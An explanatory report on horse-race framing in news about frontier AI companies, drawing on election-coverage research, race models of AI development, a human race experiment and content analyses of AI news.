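# Horse-race coverage of frontier AI companies

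## What horse-race coverage is, in elections and in AI news

Horse-race coverage is news that presents events as a contest and reports mainly who is ahead, behind or gaining. The name comes from election reporting. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, such election stories rely heavily on opinion polls and give the most positive attention to frontrunners and to underdogs who are gaining support. Much news about artificial intelligence has the same form. The contestants are frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Reporters compare them by test results, revenue, valuations, launches and hires instead of polls.

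Critics have objected to horse-race election news for decades, and some now raise the same objections to AI news. Judging whether they are right requires a way to tell horse-race stories from other stories about the same events. Communication researchers use the concept of a frame to do this.

### One event told three ways

*Framing* (1993), by the political communication scholar Robert Entman, is the usual starting point for defining a frame. It describes framing as selecting some parts of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, convey a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though many frames do only some of these. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, condemned their aggression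 as atheistic, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy.

What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was worded "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When it was worded, just as accurately, "400 people will die", 22 percent did. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the text's readers, which applies to the rest of this report.

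Suppose that a candidate for mayor, Lindqvist, promises free bus travel three weeks before the vote. Three newspapers might open their reports like this:

- Lindqvist, four points behind with three weeks to go, tried to close the gap on Monday with a promise of free buses.
- With a promise of free buses, Lindqvist is courting the outer districts, where her advisers think the election will turn.
- Free buses would cost the city 40 million a year. Lindqvist would raise the money from parking charges, so commuters in the outer districts would gain and drivers in the centre would pay.

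The opening about the four-point gap uses the horse-race frame. The one about Lindqvist's advisers uses the strategy frame, which explains what people do by the advantage they hope to gain. The one about costs uses the issue frame, which reports what someone proposes or builds, how it works and whom it affects. All three openings could be accurate, but in the horse-race version the problem is Lindqvist's deficit and the buses are her remedy, while in the issue version the problem is how to pay for transport. The horse-race version also takes less reporting, because it needs only a poll, whereas someone has to read the city budget to write the issue version.

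Researchers have often treated the horse-race and strategy frames as one. Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese (2012) reviewed this literature in *The framing of politics as strategy and game* and argued for separating the horse-race frame, which they call the "game frame", from the strategy frame. They drew up yes-or-no questions for people who code news stories. For the horse-race frame, coders check whether a story mentions standing in the polls, possible election outcomes, or anyone winning or losing, or uses the language of sports or war. For the strategy frame, they look for tactics, motives other than sincere belief in a policy, campaign style, and the media's own part in events. Finally, they judge which frame dominates the whole story, giving extra weight to the headline and opening.

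Strategy stories should be counted separately from polls and contest language because the evidence of harm differs. Aalberg and colleagues found more support for the claim that strategy stories breed cynicism than for the claim that polls and contest language do, and noted that a close race may raise interest in politics. Results also depend on whether a study asks if a story contains sports or war language or asks which frame dominates it. A long report on transport policy that includes the word "battle" contains such language, but its dominant frame is the issue frame.

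### From election research to a rule for reporters

The political scientist Thomas Patterson made the best-known version of this criticism in *Out of Order* (1993). In a random sample of front-page election stories from The New York Times, Patterson found that the game dominated fewer than half in 1960 and more than 80 percent in 1992. The evidence that such coverage is common is stronger than the evidence that it has increased. Aalberg and colleagues list several studies, using different coding rules and outlets, that found contest coverage very common but no steady increase. One of these studies also used The New York Times, from 1952 to 2000, and found that an average of 40 percent of election stories were about the horse race.

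Patterson (2016), in *News Coverage of the 2016 Presidential Primaries*, attributed reporters' reliance on horse-race coverage to the daily need for something new. A candidate's tax policy is the same on Tuesday as on Monday, but the candidate's position in the race may have changed. And since everyone assumes that candidates want to win, a reporter can interpret almost any action as a bid for votes. Patterson estimated that, in eight major American outlets, the competitive game took up more than half of primary coverage, the election process about a third, and matters of substance about a tenth. These shares are rough because he had to fit another firm's coding categories to these three, but he considered their ranking reliable.

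Patterson also described four storylines that reporters build around a candidate's position: leading, losing, gaining ground and losing ground. The position then affects how they portray the candidate in other respects. After the first four Republican contests of 2016, Ted Cruz had 17 delegates and Marco Rubio 15, and their vote shares had never been more than five points apart. But Cruz had won one state and Rubio none. Cruz's coverage in that period was 55 percent positive and Rubio's 39 percent. Reporters attributed Rubio's decline to a poor debate performance. Policy appeared in such coverage, often as what Patterson calls a token in the game. For instance, reporters cited Donald Trump's position on immigration as the reason he would probably win Arizona and lose Utah.

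In *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997), Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson extended the criticism from the content of coverage to its effects on audiences. As Aalberg and colleagues summarise the argument, strategy stories attribute self-interested motives to politicians, and people who read many of them come to see politics as self-interested. In this account, politicians notice that conflict gets them covered, and reporters believe that audiences want it, so both supply less substance. The citizens who still pay attention grow more cynical, and others stop following politics. Experiments support parts of this argument, though some scholars think the harm is exaggerated.

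The press critic Jay Rosen, who taught journalism at New York University, summarized the alternative in six words: "Not the odds, but the stakes." Rosen proposed the principle more than a decade before the 2024 American presidential campaign, according to *Focus on the Stakes, Not the Odds* (2023), but it spread during that campaign. The odds are each candidate's chances of winning. The stakes, Rosen told the CNN reporter Oliver Darcy in *Journalism professor's six-word mantra is a blueprint*, "are what might happen as a result of the election." Reporters can still cover who is winning, but "we need far more than a horse race", Rosen (2026) explains in *Jay Rosen's Internet Archive*. Rosen also admits there to having underestimated the strength of horse-race coverage, which comes partly from how well it fits with newsroom neutrality, since a reporter can say who is ahead without taking a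 side.

### The same form in AI news

Rosen noticed early on that horse-race coverage is easy to reuse. In a passage quoted in Utne Reader's *The Not-So-Great Race*, Rosen called the question of who is going to win "portable, reusable from cycle to cycle, and easily learned by newcomers". Rosen was describing elections, but the description fits other subjects just as well. *Jockeying for attention* (2024), by Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl for the Reynolds Journalism Institute, applies Rosen's rule to AI. One of its examples is a Wall Street Journal headline, "How Apple Fell Behind in the AI Arms Race".

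The parts of an election story have close counterparts in AI news. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring and comparing AI models, are like polls because they regularly supply new numbers that make a story seem scientific. Valuations are like fundraising totals, since both serve as scores and help fund the next stage of the contest. Reporters can cover a researcher's move to another company as a talent raid, much as they cover an adviser who changes campaigns. A model launch resembles a televised debate because both are scheduled events after which commentators ask who won.

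On 26 November 2026 the newsletter writer Michael Parekh put most of these scores on one page, a "scoreboard" in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). It shows an animated balance scale, with Anthropic on one side and OpenAI on the other, that settles at "neck and neck". The two companies tie on model scores. Anthropic is ahead on yearly revenue at the current rate ($81 billion against about $70 billion) and on commitments to buy computing power ($895 billion against $750 billion), and slightly behind on valuation.

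Elections and AI development differ in ways that limit how much of the election critique applies to AI news. Votes eventually show whether election polls were right, but no comparable event will settle whether a lead on a benchmark meant anything. There is also no agreed definition of winning in AI. One commentator may mean the most profit and another the most capable model, and these can point to different companies. Several AI companies can also prosper at once, whereas a mayoral election has one winner. Finally, Roth and Voitl quote the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who objects that horses run in straight lines and AI progress does not, so recent gains are a poor guide to future ones.

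The largest difference is that readers of election news can vote on the outcome, while readers of AI news have no vote on which company leads. In PressThink's *Why Political Coverage is Broken* (2011), Rosen recommends asking how any familiar kind of journalism positions the people who use it. Horse-race election news treats voters as spectators of a game between insiders. Readers of AI news may buy shares, choose a chatbot for their office, look for a job, or elect legislators who will regulate the industry. A company's rank is useful to a shareholder but much less useful to someone deciding what the law should require of all the companies. The complaint that horse-race coverage withholds what voters need therefore applies only partly to AI news, and a critic has to specify which readers lack what information.

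Conflict in a story does not by itself make it horse-race coverage. AI companies do compete, and a reporter who left that out would misdescribe the industry. In a study of German television news before the 2009 federal election, *Deliberative qualities of generic news frames* distinguishes between framing politics as a strategic game and framing it as substantive contestation, in which parties oppose each other over the issue itself. Game framing was consistently associated with poorer public debate, while the results for contestation framing were mixed.

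In AI news, reporting that companies compete is different from using their rank to organise the story. For example, a report might say that a company cut its safety testing from eight weeks to two because a rival had announced a launch date. Competition is the cause in that story, but the subject is the testing. Another report might say that the company beat its rival to market by three days. A rough check is to delete every statement about who is ahead, which would leave the testing report mostly intact but remove the point of the launch report.

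### A "two-horse race" in Fortune

*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), a commentary published in Fortune on 4 December 2026, organises its whole argument around rank. It concerns Anthropic's initial public offering, the company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Igor Pejic, an outside contributor who has written a book on technology investing, addresses a business audience.

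Pejic argues that building strong models takes enormous sums and that cash "often translates linearly to model quality". The offering gave Anthropic access to public investors' money, which OpenAI lacks. Anthropic's shares then jumped, slumped and recovered, as technology listings ordinarily do, rather than soaring, so Pejic expects investors to be wary of a second, riskier AI listing. OpenAI would probably have to sell shares at less than its last private valuation target, and without the cash it would fall behind, leaving Anthropic and Google in contention.

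Nearly every step in Pejic's argument rests on a financial or market figure. Anthropic raised $107 billion, including a private placement, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, when observers had expected $2 trillion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, accounting differences aside. Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. Pejic links to a newspaper, a business data site, a venture capital firm and an OpenAI announcement for these figures and for OpenAI's plans to go public. Pejic treats model quality as something money buys and cites no benchmark to measure it.

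Verbs and phrases about position appear just as regularly. Google "seems to be trailing", OpenAI's lead among consumers "is shrinking dramatically", Anthropic "is catching up", and one subheading is a question about whether OpenAI can catch up while private. These descriptions closely fit Patterson's storylines. The writer presents Google as gaining ground, with momentum "on its side", and OpenAI as losing it. As in the coverage of Rubio, the writer gives a reason for the decline, saying that OpenAI made "a key mistake" when it put consumers before businesses.

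Pejic's account of the listing, OpenAI's finances and the business market does not mention AI safety. It does mention two matters of public concern, but treats each as a factor in the race. One is news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, which Pejic gives as a reason the shares rose. An issue story would have covered whose data was at risk and how soon to change systems. The other is the political backlash against AI, which Pejic presents as a difficulty for companies that want to list.

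It would be unfair to criticise Pejic heavily for this, because the commentary was meant to tell investors which companies can pay for the next models, and ranking is a sensible way to organise the answer. One commentary also doesn't represent the whole magazine. Six days earlier, Fortune had published *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a long report by its own journalist on Anthropic's break with the safety movement that helped to create it. A bigger problem for the commentary is that Parekh had announced a different two-horse race eight days before it, between Anthropic and OpenAI. They picked different leaders because Parekh gave weight to model scores and revenue while Pejic gave weight to losses and access to capital, and the race has no end point that could show who was right.

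### Two charges

One of the two main criticisms of horse-race AI coverage is that the frame filters which risks get reported. If it does, coverage would include a danger that changes a company's standing, as the encryption finding did in Pejic's commentary, and tend to omit one that affects only people outside the contest. But the frame does not always exclude such risks. In September 2026, a trade publication for financial advisers ran *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026), which puts the listing contest and the companies' gravest warnings in the same headline. Parekh had also written about insiders' fears of their own unreleased models, in a separate post the day before the scoreboard, and linked the two. It remains unclear which risks reporters cover, how prominently they cover them, and whether they explain them or only mention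 them in passing.

The other charge is that the frame makes caution look like losing. When a company delays a model for more testing, or declines to release one, reporters can easily write it up as a lost lead. "The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First", the headline of Singh (2026) in *Anthropic*, is a mild example. The founders had kept their chatbot Claude from the public because they feared starting an AI race, and the headline presents that decision as giving up first place. But it also puts the company's worth at $1.5 trillion, so a reader could as easily conclude that waiting did no lasting damage. Singh was writing four years later, with the outcome known. The charge applies most strongly to stories written during a delay, when rivals are launching and nobody can yet say what the company will lose by waiting or what waiting will prevent.

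## Arguments for how a contest story could discourage caution

Critics worry that contest stories make caution look like losing, and that companies respond by taking less care. They usually assume that this happens in three steps. First, reporters write about changes in rank, so a danger that changes nobody's rank gets fewer stories. Second, when a company slows down, readers can see the position it loses but not the harm it prevents. Third, investors, recruits and officials read the rankings, which gives the company a reason not to slow down. Researchers have observed parts of this process, but much of it is inference.

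### From a change in rank to a company's decision

A news story needs an event to report. Model launches, funding rounds and benchmark results each happen on a particular day and can change the ranking, but many risks are not tied to a particular day. For example, if a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write in their second language, the fault could persist for a year without any event to report, until someone publishes a study or sues. Patterson makes this point about election reporters, who need something new every day. Extending it to AI reporters is an inference that only a count of stories could confirm.

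The drawbacks of a delay are easier to see than its benefits. If a company holds a model back for two months of extra tests and a rival launches in the meantime, everyone can see the company drop a place on the benchmark tables that day. The tests might uncover a fault that would have helped criminals break into hospital computers, but once engineers fix it, nobody can point to the victims there would have been. This imbalance is inherent in prevention, so it hardly needs evidence. It is less clear how much reporters add to it, since they can also describe what the tests found.

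*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the same imbalance for competing economies. It treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment, in which AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, as a future one. Each side's security equals its own capability minus the opponent's capability times a rivalry coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, a side at 10 facing an opponent at 8 has security of 2. If it pauses while the opponent reaches 9, its security falls to 1, and the formula does not count any safety gained by pausing. The formula is an assumption about what states want, not a finding about companies, but a scoreboard of AI companies also leaves out safety gains.

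There is less direct evidence about how companies respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists what a leading company can gain: market share, the best researchers and data, and influence over industry standards. It also describes companies releasing models quickly after a rival's announcement and cutting planned safety evaluations short. This claim is plausible but general, and no measurement supports it. *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asserts that public perceptions of AI shape national leaders' calculations and that a perceived arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety.

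Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies themselves promoting the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. If officials hear about the race directly from the companies, news coverage may add little to what they already believe.

Companies' own explanations come closest to direct evidence. When Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futures Garden's essay *The AI Race* quotes the remark and attributes the decision to the race metaphor. But Kaplan was talking about competitors, and a company can watch its competitors without reading the news. His remark is evidence that companies respond to rivals, but it is still an inference that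 they respond to coverage of rivals.

### A model in which knowing the rival raises the danger

The best-known formal argument that information about rivals can be harmful comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each team chooses how careful to be. Three quantities matter:

- Capability (c) is a team's skill at building AI.
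- Safety level (s) is how much care a team takes, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it comes first, works without causing a disaster.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability, c, minus its level of precaution, s. The team with the highest score wins. Each team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is how much worse the team considers that outcome than its own success.

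Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. So the follower gains by overtaking when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most its lead divided by the enmity. (If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.) With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the maximum is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

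To check this, suppose the leader chooses 0.4. The follower could win by dropping to just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by winning. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would drop to just under 0.4 and win, because its payoff would be almost 0.4 instead of 0.3. The leader would like to be more careful, but it would then lose to a less careful rival.

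In this model, the risk of disaster is highest when two teams are "neck and neck". If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the safety level that the leading team can maintain without losing its lead falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

The abstract of the paper states a broader result, that the danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. To compare different amounts of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with equal probability. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

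| Maximum capability (µ) and enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but real companies know a good deal about their own abilities, so the relevant comparison for them is between the last two columns. The abstract is too general about this comparison, because learning about the rival lowers the danger in the top row and raises it in the bottom row. The body of the paper acknowledges that both can happen.

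In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", a team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety when it is weak, so the winner is careless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner skimps on safety if the race is close. As µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, rises, close races become rarer, but pairs of weak teams become rarer faster. Extra competitors make close races more common. With µ at 2, all capabilities public, and each team considering a rival's win as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

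### When information makes a race safer

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption. Their players are states developing a dangerous military technology, and a better score only improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55 percent of the time, and at 10 it wins about 88 percent. As decisiveness grows without limit, their model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

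Making capabilities public leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, but to cut back on safety to win if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, which has strong enmity, public information becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6.

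The paper illustrates the two effects with Cold War cases. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months. That gap was small and public, whereas in the missile race the gap was secret and the claims about it were false. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. The Americans learned the truth in 1961, when they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers picked these cases to match the model's predictions, so the cases show how the model works but don't test it. Still, the missile race suggests that a false ranking can do more harm than a true one. The paper's one remark about the media similarly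 warns that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may raise risk.

How decisive the contest between AI companies is depends on what they are competing for. Several companies can prosper by selling chatbots and coding tools, which suggests that decisiveness is low and that public information should help. A company that expects whoever builds the first highly capable system to win the whole market would see the contest as highly decisive. The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster also fits AI companies poorly, because a company in third place can still release a dangerous model. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed their model so that the loser's safety also mattered, both sides took less care because each received less of the benefit of its own precautions.

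A large lead does not always make a race safe, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, covers when they deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. When the rivalry is moderate, the state that is behind avoids deploying early unless it catches up. If the states are very hostile, it deploys early even while behind, and the shared risk can fall as it closes the gap.

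In two recent models of firms, secrecy makes it harder to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop advancing and keep earning from what they have already built. A disaster would permanently end both firms' earnings. The firms can stop in time if each sees immediately when the other has stopped and trusts it to act rationally. When trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own) ends in disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, which makes a slower pace harder to sustain.

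In *Racing to Ruin*, it helps if each firm can see that the other has stopped and believes that the stop is sincere. A table of who is ahead does not provide that information or assurance. Coverage that explains each pause as a tactic might even reduce the trust that the firms need, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### People playing rival companies

There is also some evidence from an experiment with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who was further along at the end won a prize. But Unsafe choices built up a risk that the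 winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The most consistent pattern the researchers found when they then explored the data was that players copied their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

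The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. After both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this association was statistically significant only after an adjustment for first-round choices, and then barely (p = 0.048). Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading these associations as causal. Every participant could see the state of the race, so the experiment did not test the effect of hiding it.

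### Race rhetoric and three replies

Neither the models nor the experiment includes journalists, and the players learn about each other directly, so applying the results to news coverage is an inference. Companies might learn something new about a rival's capabilities from coverage. Coverage might also change their beliefs about the contest, such as how much first place is worth or how hostile their rivals are. In the worked example above, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent, even though nobody has learned anything about capabilities.

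Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they considered include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up their argument and warns that people who think in terms of a race come to see ethical considerations as obstacles to remove. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, likewise suggest that belief in a race, "whether real or not", may lead some developers to cut corners.

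*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about governments, adds that belief in a race could be self-fulfilling. A government that expects its opponent to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, may start racing and so cause the opponent to race too. These arguments are about what race talk could do, and none of these works measures whether a company that hears more of it does less testing.

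One objection is that the companies would be rivals even without the press. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree, saying that the rhetoric reflects real changes, including competition between companies for scarce researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the story of a US-China race largely a fiction, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), but added that there is a race to AGI, mainly between American companies.

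A company might also move too fast without any influence from the press. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three causes: the contest with rivals, the low weight a company gives to the distant future, and the harm that falls on others. Contest coverage could most plausibly add to the rivalry, and it has no obvious effect on the other two causes.

Another reply is that companies know their rivals better than reporters do. They can test a competing model on the day it launches and hire people who worked on it, and *Against racing to AGI* notes that talent still flows between leading labs. A headline about the ranking is unlikely to teach OpenAI's engineers much about Anthropic's public models, though a leak about an unreleased model might. This is a strong objection to the idea that coverage harms safety by informing developers, but a weaker one to the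 idea that it does so by influencing investors, recruits and officials, who cannot run such tests and rely more on what they read.

Publicity can also punish carelessness and reward care. If a newspaper reports that a company cut its safety tests short, customers may leave and regulators may ask questions. In several of the scenarios that Han and colleagues modelled, rewarding developers who follow safety measures kept choices safe and could even speed up development. In the experiment with paired players, participants were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it, so careful conduct may spread when others can see it. But publicity can have these effects only after a reporter finds out how long the tests lasted and what they covered.

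## Content analyses: how often AI news is told as a contest

Roth and Voitl, writing for the Reynolds Journalism Institute, say that news reports "often" present AI developments as races between companies or nations. Checking this claim requires a content analysis, in which researchers code many stories by fixed rules and count how often a feature occurs. Almost all of the many content analyses of AI news measured features such as tone, topics or who gets quoted, rather than rivalry between companies. The main count of contest language ends in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT, and such language appeared in little more than 1 percent of articles that mentioned AI.

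### Contest words near "AI", 2012 to 2020

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study for CSET, searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. It looked for four frames in the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI.

| Frame | What the story describes | Occurrences, 2012 to 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between two or more actors, such as governments or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
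| World without work | AI replacing human labour | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | AI creating great wealth | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | Weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision | 480 | 0.2% |

Of the articles, 3,207, or 2.6 percent, used at least one of the four frames. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it occurred about as often as the other three combined, but its share of AI articles had peaked in 2015. More than 95 percent of the articles had no frame that the researchers could identify.

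The search counted an article as competition when a mention of AI appeared within 20 characters, or three or four words, of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". The rule catches "the AI arms race", but it misses "Google's newest chatbot has pulled ahead of Anthropic's on three tests", which is horse-race coverage without any of the listed terms. The narrow window can also exclude relevant articles. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists a sample headline from its collection, published by the South China Morning Post, about Chinese companies in a "race to build country's best AI chatbot". "Race" and "AI" are 25 characters apart, so the headline would fail even if "race" alone were a search term. The rule can also include articles that aren't about competition, since "Hospitals use AI in battle against sepsis" seems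 to meet it.

To check for misses, Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of the articles and found six, or 2.4 percent, that the search should have caught. Even a small share of misses matters because the frames are rare. If the search missed 2.4 percent of the roughly 122,000 articles in which it found nothing, it missed about 2,900, nearly as many as it found. The true share for the four frames together may therefore be closer to 5 percent, although six articles are too few for a precise estimate.

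The definition of an unframed article matters more than the misses. Imbrie and colleagues give "straightforward financial reporting" as an example. A report that Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's would fit that description, but it would also count as horse-race coverage by the standards researchers apply to elections.

Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43 percent of the AI articles and 30 percent of the competition ones, so much of the material was not journalism. The database also lacked The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, MIT Technology Review and The Verge. The counts for individual outlets allow a rough correction. About 3 percent of AI articles in both The New York Times and Forbes used the competition frame, compared with about 1 percent of PR Newswire's. In the Times, killer robots appeared more often (121 occurrences)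 than competition (105).

The competition frame covers rivalry between countries as well as between companies, which is its biggest drawback for studying company rivalry. Competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation and Donald Trump more than any other person. AI companies made up 36 percent of all mentions of organisations in these articles and US government bodies 17 percent, but these figures cannot separate the two kinds of rivalry, because a story about a race between the United States and China can easily mention Google. The earlier CSET study, *Mainframes*, also combines the two. The companies it most often linked to the frame came from the United States, Japan, Finland, India and China, while the foreign institutions it most often linked to the frame's use as a call to action were the French and Russian governments. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that later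 research should separate rivalry between states from competition for talent among companies.

The 1.3 percent and the election figures come from different methods, so comparing them does not show that AI news is almost free of contest stories. Imbrie and colleagues searched for pairs of words in anything that mentioned AI, including advertisements for software. In the comparisons that Aalberg and colleagues reviewed, coders read election stories and judged each as a whole. The contest and strategy frames together dominated 67 percent of these stories in American newspapers, 50 percent in Swedish ones, and between 53 and 66 percent of stories in Belgium, Britain, Norway and Spain.

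The share of contest coverage also varies with timing. Aalberg and colleagues cite one campaign in which it rose from 57 percent three weeks before the vote to 72 percent in the last week. They also cite a study of Danish public-service news in which policy coverage dominated outside election periods. AI has no election day, but contest coverage may rise in the week of a big launch as it does at the end of a campaign, and a nine-year average would not show it.

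### Who gets quoted

Later researchers looked at sources more than at contest language. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) describes a study by the New Protagonist Network, a project that examines the technology industry's influence on AI reporting. The study covered New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry, and the rest came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Barakat does not state how many articles the project coded, so it is hard to judge how much these shares would differ in another three-month period.

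The sources journalists quote could affect how much they cover AI as a contest. Company staff know launch dates and sales figures, and they have reasons to talk about competitors. But company staff also include safety researchers, so a story with a high share of industry quotes could still be about test results. One of Barakat's examples touches on race talk. The article credited industry insiders as experts, but attributed the warning that debates over technological leadership could hurt regulation to unnamed "civil society groups and academics".

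Barakat also describes how the Times presented some actors as heroes and others as villains, with Anthropic and OpenAI as one of the opposing pairs. This is the closest the study comes to company rivalry, but Barakat doesn't count how often it appears. It also concerns character more than rank, since the same article could portray OpenAI as both the villain and the winner.

The industry's share looks much smaller in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, by Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, which counted interpretations of AI instead of people quoted. Eleven coders identified each interpretation in 1,588 articles from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, published between November 2020 and November 2022, and recorded who voiced it. Journalists themselves voiced 63 percent of the interpretations, business figures 13 percent and scientists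 12 percent. Without the journalists, the business share rises to 36 percent, still about half of Barakat's figure. The different counting method may explain some of that gap, and the different newspapers and years may explain some as well.

Zai and colleagues sorted these interpretations into six frames, none of which was a contest between companies. If a story warned that a country was falling behind in AI, the coders filed it under economic consequences. A story about one company overtaking another would have gone under economic consequences or progress, or received no frame.

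In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded the sources and tone of 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three quarters of the articles cited someone from a company, while only eight articles cited an activist. Of the articles in which every source had a stake in the product under discussion, 71 percent mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those in which no source had such a stake.

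The sources may not have caused the tone, since a reporter writing about a useful new product will naturally call the people who made it. Reporters could also resist their sources. Among New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 percent still stressed drawbacks because the journalists added their own criticism, compared with 7 percent in The Wall Street Journal.

A few reporters can greatly affect counts like these. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier sample of 3,098 articles published over 11 years by four British and American outlets. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them. If a reporter that prolific tended to write or avoid contest stories, the totals would reflect it.

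### Whether AI news leaves out risk

AI news mentions risks fairly often, although critics say that the horse-race frame filters them out. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year of coverage from before ChatGPT's release and found that 46 percent of articles stressed benefits and 37 percent stressed costs. More than half mentioned technical shortcomings, and about a quarter mentioned concerns about power, regulation and oversight. Grand promises were rarer than disappointment with what AI could do, and only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Vicsek and colleagues were measuring hype, and a story can rank companies without hype, so their results don't show how often AI news is told as a contest.

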